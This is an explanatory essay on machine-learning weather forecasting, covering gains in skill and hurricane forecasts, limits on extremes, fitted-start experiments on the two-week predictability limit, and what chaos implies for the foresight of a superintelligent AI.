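"A decade of progress" is therefore a fair summary, though it slightly overstates the gain for rainfall. Rodwell and colleagues found that rainfall forecasts gained two days in 14 years, and at that rate the AIFS gain equals four to seven years of progress.

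Part of the improvement near the ground has little to do with predicting the flow of the atmosphere. In the first days of a forecast, AIFS improves surface temperature forecasts even where it doesn't improve those at 850 hPa, probably in part because its training data included ECMWF's analysis of the land surface. The German weather service gets some of the same benefit with a physics-based ensemble, which beats ECMWF's for surface temperature up to day 4, mostly because the service keeps adjusting the ensemble's parameters.

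AIFS also makes fewer large errors. In winter, outside the tropics, its ensemble typically has 10–20% fewer of them in five-day surface temperature forecasts, and at times 50% fewer. Its forecasts for a given day also change less from one run to the next, which makes them easier to plan around. For temperature at 850 hPa, they are about 20% less "jumpy" than those of the physics-based model.

The machine-learning model forecasts surface temperature less accurately than the physics-based model in mountainous areas. Its grid spacing is 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based model, which ECMWF still considers indispensable for fine detail. In September 2025, Magnusson also showed cloud forecasts that were too smooth and an ensemble that produced snow where none should fall.

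### Hurricanes

Learned models have had their most visible success in forecasting tropical cyclones. Forecasters used to need two kinds of physics-based model for these storms. Global models were best at predicting a storm's track, because large-scale winds steer it. Predicting its strength required a regional model with a much finer grid, because strength depends on processes near the storm's core.

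Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, based on FGN, forecasts both the track and the strength of cyclones with one network. The developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and on records of almost 5,000 storms, so it learns from storms' measured strength as well as from smoother data on a global grid. The results appeared in Nature in August 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model added more than a day of lead time to forecasts of track, strength and the extent of strong winds for storms from 2023 and 2024. Its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Google DeepMind equates this gain with a decade of progress at the pace of the last 20 years.

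Outside tests support the claim about tracks. Chalumeau and colleagues compared FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. They measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the places where the storm went, and FGN did better for about 90% of the storms. GenCast did better than ECMWF's ensemble for 78%. These percentages don't show how large the advantage was.

Results from the 2026 season are more convincing, because the forecasters didn't know the outcome. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports scores for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's model had lower track errors than every other publicly available model, and its five-day errors were up to 30% lower than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. For storm strength, the model did only about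 as well as the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best.

The official forecasts are at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. Lowry explains that the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't redirect an evacuation every six hours. Google DeepMind's forecasts had by far the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, but the early ones shifted erratically.

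WeatherNext Cyclones predicts a hurricane's strength using a grid spacing of 28 kilometres, although forecasters had thought this required very fine resolution. Google DeepMind reports good results even from a smaller model at 111 kilometres, and says nobody fully understands why. The weather surrounding a storm evidently contains more information about its future strength than physics-based models had been able to use.

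### Training and running costs

WeatherNext Cyclones produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one TPU, a Google chip designed for machine learning, so the 1,000 forecasts it now makes for each cyclone take less than 17 hours of chip time. Diffusion models such as GenCast take longer. Chalumeau and colleagues used over 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to produce 12,500 forecasts, an average of about half an hour each, with GenCast and another learned model, FourCastNet 3.

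Much of the saving in computation comes from using a coarser grid and fewer time steps. AIFS's 31-kilometre grid has about a twelfth as many columns as a 9-kilometre grid. AIFS also represents the atmosphere at 13 levels instead of 137 and takes about a fiftieth as many steps. A physics-based model on such a grid would also need less computation, by a factor of about 400 according to the rule for how computation scales with the grid, but its forecasts would be worse. The learned models' achievement is to remain accurate with so little detail.

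Training a model takes more computing than running any single forecast, but developers train each version only once. GraphCast's training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, or some 21,500 chip-hours. This is small for an AI system, but it excludes the computing for the reanalysis and the daily analysis, for which ECMWF still needs a supercomputer.

### Weather outside the training data

Learned models might fail when the weather is unlike anything in their training data. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an Nvidia model, and using it to forecast Category 5 storms. The model forecast ordinary weather as well as before, but it couldn't predict the strongest storms after training only on weaker ones. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there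 because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

This is the best evidence of a real limit, because the experiment removes all major storms from the training data and changes nothing else. But it concerns one model that makes single forecasts. It is also a harsher test than most real records pose, because a temperature that breaks the record in one town has usually occurred somewhere else.

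Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's single physics-based forecast with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi for record-breaking local heat, cold and wind. The physics-based forecast had smaller errors.

Later studies object to how Zhang and colleagues scored the models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that they scored only the cases in which a record occurred. This favours models that often predict extremes, because their false alarms aren't counted.

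An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. On ten days with the same outlook, the temperature reaches a record 40 °C three times and 35 °C seven times. One model always forecasts the average, 36.5 °C. Another has no extra information about which days will set a record, but adds 2 °C and always forecasts 38.5 °C. On the record days, the second model is off by 1.5 °C and the first by 3.5 °C, but over all ten days the second model's average error is 2.9 °C and the first's is 2.1 °C.

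*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* finds that the physics-based and learned models contain similar amounts of information about extremes and differ mostly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects each model's calibration and finds GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including for thresholds that correspond to records.

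Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that newer learned ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat over land, in every region and at every lead time considered. The learned ensembles also missed fewer records, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the result. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports an advantage for learned ensembles on most variables and lead times, even beyond local records. The finding of Zhang and colleagues therefore no longer supports a general claim that learned models fail on records. It still holds for single forecasts designed to approximate an average, and is a good reason not to use such a forecast alone for warnings.

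Machine-learning models can struggle with storms that behave unusually, even when their strength is ordinary. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of storms from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. It is less clear whether the newer ensembles share this weakness, since their average track scores could hide it.

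The most persistent fault of machine-learning models is that they make storms too weak. In a two-day forecast for Storm Éowyn, which struck Ireland in January 2025, AIFS located the strongest winds more accurately than the physics-based model but put them at 33 metres per second instead of 46. Lowry calls AIFS's 2025 hurricane intensity forecasts "absolutely atrocious" and worse than climatology. The fault comes partly from the training data, because ERA5 also makes cyclones too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's gridded winds were still too weak after further training on ECMWF's sharper operational analyses.

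This fault looks easier to fix than the one Sun and colleagues found. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second learned model that uses the forecast weather around a storm to predict the error in AIFS's forecast of the storm's strength. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction made AIFS's intensity forecasts about as accurate as those of leading systems, and Lowry reports that it cut the error by a factor of three. For now it works only with the single forecast, not the ensemble.

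### One step or a faster trend?

According to Google's *Ask a Scientist*, forecasting has historically gained one day per decade, while the company's cyclone models gained a day in a single generation. If every new generation added another day, forecasting would be improving much faster than before. But the jump could also be a one-time gain from removing errors that physics-based models had carried for decades.

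Scaling studies measure how a model's error falls as its size, training data or computing power grows. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) compares five machine-learning models, including AIFS and GraphCast, and fits power laws to their errors. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) looks for the best balance between model size and data at each level of computing power.

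Even a reliable power law would give only modest gains in lead time. If ten times the computing power cuts a model's error by 21%, and errors double every day and a half, each tenfold increase adds half a day. Physics-based forecasting shows the same diminishing returns, though machine-learning models start from much less computing power. Most scaling studies measure the error after a single forecast step. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) instead refits the power laws at lead times of up to ten days, which is closer to what forecasters need to know.

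Data will be harder to scale than computing power. Models usually train on about 40 years of ERA5, which reaches back only to 1940. Using all of it would roughly double the training data, but the early decades are much less accurate. Developers can also add simulated weather and other datasets. Beucler and colleagues report that adding data generally helped Aurora, a model trained on many sources, but that poorly matched data made some of its forecasts worse.

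The starting analysis also limits forecasts. Craig estimated that a perfect model would extend mid-latitude forecasts by a day and a half from today's initial conditions. On the example error curve used earlier, a 10% cut in error extends the forecast by about half a day between days 5 and 7. If both figures are roughly right, AIFS has already achieved a third of the gain possible without a better analysis. Learned methods may also improve the analysis, but that work is at an earlier stage.

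Since AIFS launched, progress looks more like a single jump in skill than a faster trend. In October 2025, ECMWF's advisory committee noted that the skill of AIFS and several other learned models had fallen slightly over the previous 12 months, which harder weather could explain. The second version of AIFS, which ECMWF (2026) introduced on 12 May, added its first learned forecasts of waves and snow cover, but ECMWF did not claim a comparable jump in the standard scores. Google's models are still improving, and the company released WeatherNext 3 in September (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). But FGN beat GenCast on only 61% of the 2025 storms, a narrower margin than either had over the physics-based ensemble.

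Two years of daily forecasts are too few to show whether forecasts are now improving faster than before. Running each new version on the same past dates, outside its training data, would remove the effect of some years being easier to forecast than others. If improvement has sped up, these tests would show repeated gains well above the old rate of 2.4 hours of lead time per year.

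## Whether machine-learning models show a limit longer than two weeks

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington have used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They found starting states from which the model produced useful forecasts of 2020's weather for 27.5 days. But they used the later weather to find those states, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Other researchers have shown that learned models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that produces the limit in simulations, but disagree about whether this is a fault.

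### Fitting a starting state to the weather that followed

Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can calculate how a small change in each starting value would alter the error of the forecast. Vonich and Hakim used this to improve the starting state by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every value a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new start = old start − step size × ∂(forecast error)/∂(start)

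The researchers kept the network fixed. For each date, they ran a forecast from ERA5's state of the atmosphere, compared it with ERA5 at every six-hour step, adjusted the starting values and ran the forecast again. They began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it three days at a time, with up to 100 rounds of adjustment at each length. Fitting a long forecast all at once is much harder because its error varies very irregularly with the starting values.

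In 2024 they tried an earlier version of the method on the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021. The error in the ten-day forecast fell by 85%, and some benefit lasted for about 22 days. The larger study covers 732 forecasts, two a day throughout 2020, a year that was not in GraphCast's training data.

When they adjusted the starting conditions to fit the following 14 days, the mean squared error on day 10 fell by 86% on average, equivalent to a cut of about 63% in root-mean-square error. The reductions in mean squared error ranged from 77% to 91%.

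For 61 of the dates, they extended the fit to 32 days, the most their processor's memory allowed. These forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary GraphCast forecasts on day 5. The anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and was still statistically significant on day 33.

The adjustments were small, typically about 0.3 °C for temperature at 850 hPa and 5 metres for 500 hPa height, which is roughly the size of the errors in an ordinary analysis. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other studies have found that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak, so the average adjustment is probably correcting a real error there. But adding it to the starting conditions of every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%. Most of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each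 date, and for temperature and wind these had little in common from one day to the next.

### What a fitted start can prove

In a twin experiment, the limit is the time at which two runs from almost the same state become unrelated. Vonich and Hakim instead define the limit as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. They argue that if small-scale errors imposed a two-week limit, no starting state should give a skilful forecast of the real weather for 30 days. Such states exist, so they think the most natural explanation is that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days.

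An invented system shows why this doesn't follow. Its value doubles each day, and then a coin toss adds or subtracts 1. A model of the system includes the doubling but leaves out the coin toss.

| Day | Coin toss | Actual value | Model from the exact start | Model from a fitted start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
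| 4 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 6 | +1 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The exact start leads to an error of 11 by day 6. The fitted start is wrong, but it keeps the model within 1 of the actual value throughout. A start like this exists for any series of tosses, however long. Finding it requires knowing the tosses in advance, because the start is ½ − ¼ − ⅛ + 1/16 − 1/32 + 1/64, and the tosses determine the signs in order. A starting state that tracks a system for a month can therefore exist even if nobody could forecast the system for more than a few days.

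Mathematicians call this shadowing. For some chaotic systems, they have proved that if small disturbances push the system off course at every step, some undisturbed path still stays close to the disturbed one. Hakim and colleagues suggested in their 2025 talk that the fitted forecasts shadow the real weather. In the atmosphere, thunderstorms too small for GraphCast's 1-degree grid could supply the disturbances, as the coin does in the example. Nobody has proved that the theorem applies to GraphCast, but the example shows that 30-day fits are compatible with a two-week limit.

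The fits also need very high precision. Fits beyond 14 days failed in single-precision arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits, so Vonich and Hakim had to switch to double precision. When they ran GraphCast twice from slightly different states, the difference doubled about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, an error of 75 nanometres in the height of the 500 hPa surface grows to 80 metres in 30 days. Even if the atmosphere were predictable for a month, no instrument could measure its initial state this precisely.

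The 732 forecasts fitted to 14 days also provide a fairer test, because the fit did not use the weather after day 14. By day 14, the fitted forecasts were already about as inaccurate as ordinary forecasts are after five days. Their errors then grew much as they do in an ordinary forecast, and their advantage over the unadjusted forecasts had gone by about day 30. A new forecast started from the day-14 analysis would have predicted the later weather more accurately.

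### Smoothing, overfitting and a second model

Vonich and Hakim anticipated the objection that their forecasts score well because they are smooth. They measured how strongly the forecast patterns varied, and separated errors in the real pattern from added noise. For most variables, the forecasts varied about as much as ERA5 while the errors fell. The anomaly correlation, which doesn't rise when a forecast just weakens its highs and lows, also gives a limit of about 30 days. This evidence answers the objection convincingly, and smoothing is not the main problem with the result.

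They also checked whether the result depended on ERA5, which had supplied GraphCast's training data, the starts and the targets. They repeated the whole procedure for 12 dates with MERRA-2, a NASA reanalysis, and the errors fell by as much or slightly more. This rules out a peculiarity of ERA5 as the cause. The fits could still have captured accidents of each particular case, which is called overfitting, because they again scored each start on the weather they had fitted it to.

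Vonich and Hakim argue against overfitting on the grounds that there are only 1.6% as many starting values as values in the weather they were fitted to. But about 10.8 million starting values can still be adjusted, and the weather at neighboring grid points and times is closely related, so the targets contain much less independent information than their number suggests. Vonich and Hakim also found that ten times as many rounds of adjustment brought no appreciable improvement. This shows that the procedure reaches a stable answer, but an overfitted solution can also be stable.

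A better check is to give the same initial conditions to another model. In Pangu-Weather, which has a quite different design, the mean squared error fell by 21% on day 4, when the benefit was greatest, compared with 62% in GraphCast on the same day. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The heatwave study had found similar gains in both models and suggested that model error hardly mattered, but this did not hold in the larger sample.

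Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather starts from one moment, whereas GraphCast uses two moments six hours apart, so Pangu-Weather loses half of the adjusted information. Still, Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments compensate for GraphCast's own errors as well as correcting the analysis. In *30-day forecast?*, a report on the work for Science, Voosen (2025) noted other experts' caution that the adjusted starts might not reflect the true state of the atmosphere.

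The strongest evidence against the claim that these models show a longer limit comes from the researchers themselves. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim kept the initial conditions fixed and adjusted the network instead, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the initial conditions. Changing 1,536 numbers, about 0.004% of the network's parameters, cut the error on day 10 by 71%. Using a different adjustment for each day of the forecast cut the ten-day error by 87%.

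A good fit after adjusting the starting conditions or the network can't by itself show whether the analysis or the network was at fault, or whether the adjustment describes anything real. The reasoning that takes a good fit with adjusted starting conditions as proof of a wrong analysis would also count an equally good fit with an adjusted network as proof that the analysis was right.

To separate errors in the initial conditions from errors in GraphCast itself, Vonich and Hakim also tested changes to the initial conditions on Pangu-Weather. They accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise let the procedure adjust GraphCast's network. With this check, the adjusted initial conditions alone reduced GraphCast's error in 500 hPa height by 31%, compared with 79% without it. The improvement in Pangu-Weather's forecasts rose from 14% to 21%.

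More than half of GraphCast's original gain therefore came from changes that did not carry over to Pangu-Weather. Around day 5, a 21% cut in error is worth half a day to a day of lead time, and even that gain required knowing the later weather. The two models may also share errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that the new initial conditions are closer to the real state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now write that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty" about their earlier view that the 30-day fits were evidence for a longer intrinsic limit.

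### Tiny errors in learned models

The argument for a longer limit rests on more than fitted starting states. In the twin experiments, the rapid growth of tiny errors sets the limit. If tiny errors didn't grow this rapidly in the real atmosphere, better starting states could keep extending forecasts.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model developed in Germany. When the initial errors were a thousandth the size of today's, they grew rapidly within hours in ICON. In Pangu-Weather, they grew hardly any faster than errors of today's size. After three days, the variance among Pangu-Weather's wind forecasts was about 100,000 times smaller than among ICON's.

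Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, extended the test to six learned models. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no rapid error growth and no limit. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed faster early error growth, and GraphCast had a limit of about 15 days, compared with 12 to 13 days for ICON by the same measure.

But the learned models resembled ICON only superficially. In ICON the early errors grew where it was raining, as one would expect if thunderstorms were responsible. In the learned models they looked like noise spread over the map, and Selz and Craig traced them to rounding and other numerical errors on graphics processors. On ordinary processors, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM no longer showed any rapid error growth, and GraphCast's limit moved to about 17 days. Because the limit changes with the type of processor,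 it can't be used to infer the atmosphere's own limit. These results also qualify the earlier talk by Selz, Riemer and Craig, which had counted GraphCast among the models without a limit.

Coarse grids alone can't explain the difference. Selz and Craig also ran ICON with a grid spacing of 80 kilometres, which made it about as smooth as most of the learned models, and tiny errors still grew quickly. They attribute the difference to the training data. Analyses contain errors about a thousand times larger than the tiny ones in the test, so the data include no examples of almost identical states drifting apart. A network trained to minimise its average error therefore does best by giving almost the same forecast for almost the same start.

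In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight learned models for a year and found a related pattern. The stable models removed noise added to their inputs, while the unstable ones amplified small-scale energy. Removing noise helps a model run for a long time, but it also suppresses the small disturbances from which a butterfly effect would grow.

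Newer models that produce ensembles may have the same weakness, though the evidence is thinner. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested AIFS ENS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, and concluded that they struggle to reproduce the rapid growth of small-scale errors. However, at a scale of about 400 kilometres, the first three began with differences already at their maximum, so these could not grow. Only NeuralGCM began with much smaller differences, and these failed to grow as expected.

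All three studies used the same start date, 26 June 2021, when thunderstorms were active over North America. This hardly matters for Pangu-Weather, since a factor of 100,000 is far too large for an unusual day to explain. The evidence on the newer ensembles would be stronger with more dates and smaller initial differences.

### Coarse data and predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues agree that the cause lies in the training data, but they think it is coarse-graining, which removes small or fast features and some variables. A network that learns only the average effect of those features doesn't learn how errors in them grow.

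They tested this with networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. Tiny errors grow rapidly in PlaSim but did not in the networks trained on it. They then used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that links eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, to 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes. All their networks had the same design and differed only in the variables and time steps in the training data.

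The networks that learned only the slow variables, at the longest time step, forecast them well. Tiny errors in these networks grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The networks that learned every variable, at the shortest time step, reproduced the true system's rapid error growth but were about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables.

In these experiments, the researchers could check the true error growth. It was fast in both systems, but accurate learned models did not reproduce it. Slow error growth in GraphCast or Pangu-Weather is therefore poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

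Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards, which they call backcasting. A network similar to Pangu-Weather kept its anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.1 days into the future and 6.5 days into the past. The backward result is surprising because predicting the past should be practically impossible for a system with friction and mixing. When heat spreads through a metal bar, for example, hot and cold spots even out, so many different starting patterns end up looking almost the same. Recovering the original pattern requires amplifying the tiny differences that remain, which makes any error in them grow explosively.

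The networks can backcast because coarse data leave out much of the small-scale mixing. In the Lorenz 96 model, backcasting became much harder when the training data included all the variables at short time steps. The networks trained on coarse data have evidently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the atmosphere, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same predictability limit.

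The evidence from Pangu-Weather's networks is harder to interpret. Their horizon falls from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with hourly steps. Tiny errors also grow faster in the hourly network, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues see the same trade-off as in Lorenz 96. But the hourly network takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and Pangu-Weather's developers intended it only to fill the gaps between longer steps. Accumulated model error could explain the shorter horizon without any butterfly effect.

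Accumulated error doesn't by itself explain why two runs of the same network separate faster, because both runs use the same imperfect rules. But a numerical instability could explain both findings, and there are signs of one. The networks with short steps can behave unphysically near the poles. The hourly network also produces more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible, and its errors don't consistently grow fastest where it rains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say further study is needed to separate learned physics from such instabilities.

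The Lorenz 96 experiment is less affected by this problem because it compares networks with the same time step. Even at the shortest step, networks trained only on the slow variables mostly lacked the rapid growth, while those trained on all the variables showed it. Coarse-graining is therefore a good explanation for the missing butterfly effect, but the drop in the horizon from 9.3 to 2.0 days adds little support. Training the hourly network on sequences of 24 steps could test whether accumulated error caused the drop, since it would penalise errors that build up over a day. If the horizon then recovered to about nine days, accumulated error was probably the main cause.

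### Do physics-based models exaggerate error growth?

Vonich and Hakim suggest that the absence of rapid error growth in learned models may be realistic. If errors in thunderstorms only weakly affect the large-scale flow, physics-based models overestimate their influence, and the two-week limit is a property of those models. Analyses are not accurate enough to rule this out. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that a learned model isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based one.

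The learned models' better forecasts don't necessarily add support, because they start with errors of today's size, and errors of that size grow at fairly similar rates in both kinds of model. Learned models could therefore be more accurate for the next ten days and still misrepresent how errors a thousand times smaller grow.

Selz and Craig ran ICON with a 2.5-kilometre grid, which computed deep thunderstorms directly instead of using a formula for them. After three days, the variance that grew from tiny errors was about four times larger than with a 20-kilometre grid. If crude thunderstorm formulas were exaggerating the growth, it should have been slower on the finer grid. Finer models could still share some other fault, but this result makes the suggested exaggeration less likely.

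Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, and the evidence favours their view. The best estimate of the limit for forecasting daily large-scale weather remains about two weeks, although it depends on simulations of errors that nobody can yet observe.

### A forecast without hindsight

A real-time test could show that the estimate is wrong. On 15 March, for example, researchers would adjust a model's starting state for 1 March to fit the observations of the past two weeks. They would run the model from that state to 30 days past 15 March and publish the forecast before anyone knew the outcome. They would have to keep the model and the fitting procedure fixed and issue a new forecast every day for at least a year, so that nobody could select the easy cases.

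A test for a limit longer than two weeks should use the anomaly correlation of single forecasts of 500 hPa height outside the tropics, scored for individual days. Weekly averages and probability forecasts can have skill beyond two weeks anyway, so they would not test the limit. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, forecasts with a tenth of today's initial error kept a correlation above 0.6 for 13 to 15 days. If real forecasts stayed above 0.6 for an average of 20 days, those simulations would be badly wrong. Starting a second, independent model from the same initial states would show whether the improvement came from a better estimate of the atmosphere at the start of the forecast.

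A horizon of ten days would be much less conclusive, because the starting states might not be good enough. To confirm the limit, forecasters would have to keep reducing the initial error and see whether the gains shrink. Under both views, the gains would be similar until the errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, and no analysis is close to that.

Researchers already have most of the tools for such a test. *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model* (2026) fits NeuralGCM's starting state to observations over windows of several days, then measures how quickly forecasts from the end of the window lose accuracy. A fitted starting state can mislead, however. Some of the paper's four-day fits matched the observations more closely by adding patterns that made other variables less accurate and took about 18 hours to fade.

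In the 2025 talk, Hakim and colleagues said their method's use for forecasting was "less clear" and saw a more compelling use in reanalysis. Hindsight is not a drawback in reanalysis, because it describes weather that has already happened.

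## What weather forecasting implies for more intelligent forecasters

Some writers on artificial intelligence use the weather as evidence that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could not see far into the future. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. In a chaotic system, more precision adds little forecasting time, and eventually almost none.
2. Weather forecasting confirms this, since enormous growth in computing power and data has added only about a day per decade.
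3. Many systems that matter to large plans, such as brains, markets and societies, are chaotic too.
4. Long plans need long predictions.
5. A superintelligence would therefore gain little foresight over people, and little power from it.

Heninger and Johnson come close to this argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They define superintelligence as having unlimited cognitive ability, computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics, so any limit on it applies to lesser systems too. They argue that long-range prediction of a chaotic system is too hard for any intelligence to do very well, and that such a system offers "diminishing returns to intelligence". But they accept that many other tasks leave ample room above human ability, and that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable.

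Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a narrower claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay lists chaos among five limits on what intelligence can achieve, along with missing data, the speed of experiments, human constraints and physical laws. It says that even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system "only marginally further ahead" than today's people and computers. Yet most of the essay is about fields where Amodei expects high returns to intelligence. It suggests, for example, that more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast. Amodei therefore accepts a limit on prediction without concluding that greater intelligence would bring little extra power.

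### Computing power, measurement and pinball

Amodei's example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under each other's gravity. He explains in a footnote that errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. He adds that measurement error may limit the forecast further.

This describes weather forecasting well, but it puts the emphasis in the wrong place for three bodies. If someone specifies the starting positions and speeds exactly, the only errors are the computer's own, and each extra digit takes little extra computing. If errors grow tenfold per year, each further year requires one more digit. Doubling the horizon takes twice as many digits and, with suitable methods, perhaps 20 or 30 times the computing, so a million times the computing would extend the horizon more than tenfold. For real planets, the main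 obstacle is missing information. Astronomers have to measure the starting state, and no amount of computing or faster thinking can supply digits they haven't measured, though better instruments can provide some of them.

How much time better information buys depends on the type of chaos. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that the horizon is finite if errors grow sufficiently faster as they get smaller. If λ(e) is the growth rate of an error of size e, the time it takes to grow from e₀ to the largest tolerable error E is

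T = ∫ de / (λ(e) × e), from e₀ to E

If the error growth rate λ is constant, the forecast range grows with the logarithm of the reduction in initial error. If λ instead doubles each time the error shrinks tenfold, each tenfold reduction adds half as much time as the last, and the total range stays finite, as in Lorenz's 1969 model.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* illustrates chaos with a ball that bounces without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between them are at least 5 centimetres. A small sideways error in the ball's position changes where it hits a disk, and so the angle at which it leaves. By the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to miss a disk. AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could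 predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to locate the ball more precisely than an atom's width.

The last step is mistaken. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a ball can have both a position and a velocity, but for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the limit is an error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Quantum uncertainty alone would allow about 22 bounces to be predicted, although vibrations from heat would spoil the prediction sooner. The mistake hardly affects the broader point, since ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

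However, logarithmic returns can be large compared with what a forecaster can already do. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. With atomic precision, the player could predict nearly four times as many.

### "Useless" after ten days

Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when a guess based on historical climate data is better. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) goes further and calls prediction beyond 10 days impossible.

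The claim is roughly true of a single forecast that nobody has corrected. Its error exceeds that of climatology once the anomaly correlation r falls below 0.5, which happens at about that lead time. But the forecast still contains some information. If a forecaster weakens its highs and lows by multiplying every predicted departure from climatology by r, the typical error becomes

A × √(1 − r²)

where A is the error of a climatological forecast. This is smaller than A whenever r is above zero. At r = 0.5, the corrected forecast has an error 13% smaller than climatology's.

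Averaging an ensemble of forecasts makes much the same correction. In *Forecast skill horizon*, ECMWF's ensemble kept a small advantage over climatology for 16 to 23 days, so forecasts that far ahead are not useless.

Treating ten days as the limit also confuses practical with intrinsic predictability. Ten days is roughly how far ahead today's forecasts are useful, and the twin experiments suggest that a superintelligence might extend that by about another week. Past estimates of the intrinsic limit are also a reason for caution. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* lists estimates of 7, 10, 14 and 15 days, and ECMWF's forecasts are now useful beyond seven days, although the studies used different thresholds.

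The weather record does not clearly confirm that intelligence brings small returns. Heninger and Johnson guess that progress has been steady because exponential growth in computing power has offset an exponentially harder problem. That explains only part of the progress, since finer grids alone account for less than half of the gain since 2000. Craig and Selz cite a comparison in which ECMWF's operational forecasts gained 1.1 days of lead time between 2002 and 2018, while forecasts from the fixed ERA5 system gained 0.3. About three quarters of the progress therefore came from better models, data assimilation and computers, and about a quarter from the observing network. More recently, learned models added roughly a decade's worth of improvement while using far less computing per forecast.

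The forecasting record shows that each extra day of forecast range requires a large percentage cut in error, but not that people are running out of clever ways to make those cuts.

### From neurons to planets

Weather is unusually easy to study and forecast. Forecasters know the equations, satellites observe the whole globe, and every day brings a new test. Forecasting rain doesn't change the chance of rain. Politics and economics lack these advantages. Nobody has equations for public opinion, wars and financial crises have few close precedents, and a forecast can change the outcome. A widely believed prediction of a bank run can start one, and a pattern in share prices tends to disappear once traders exploit it. If forecasters can predict the weather only a week or two ahead even with these advantages, the limit for politics and economics could be shorter.

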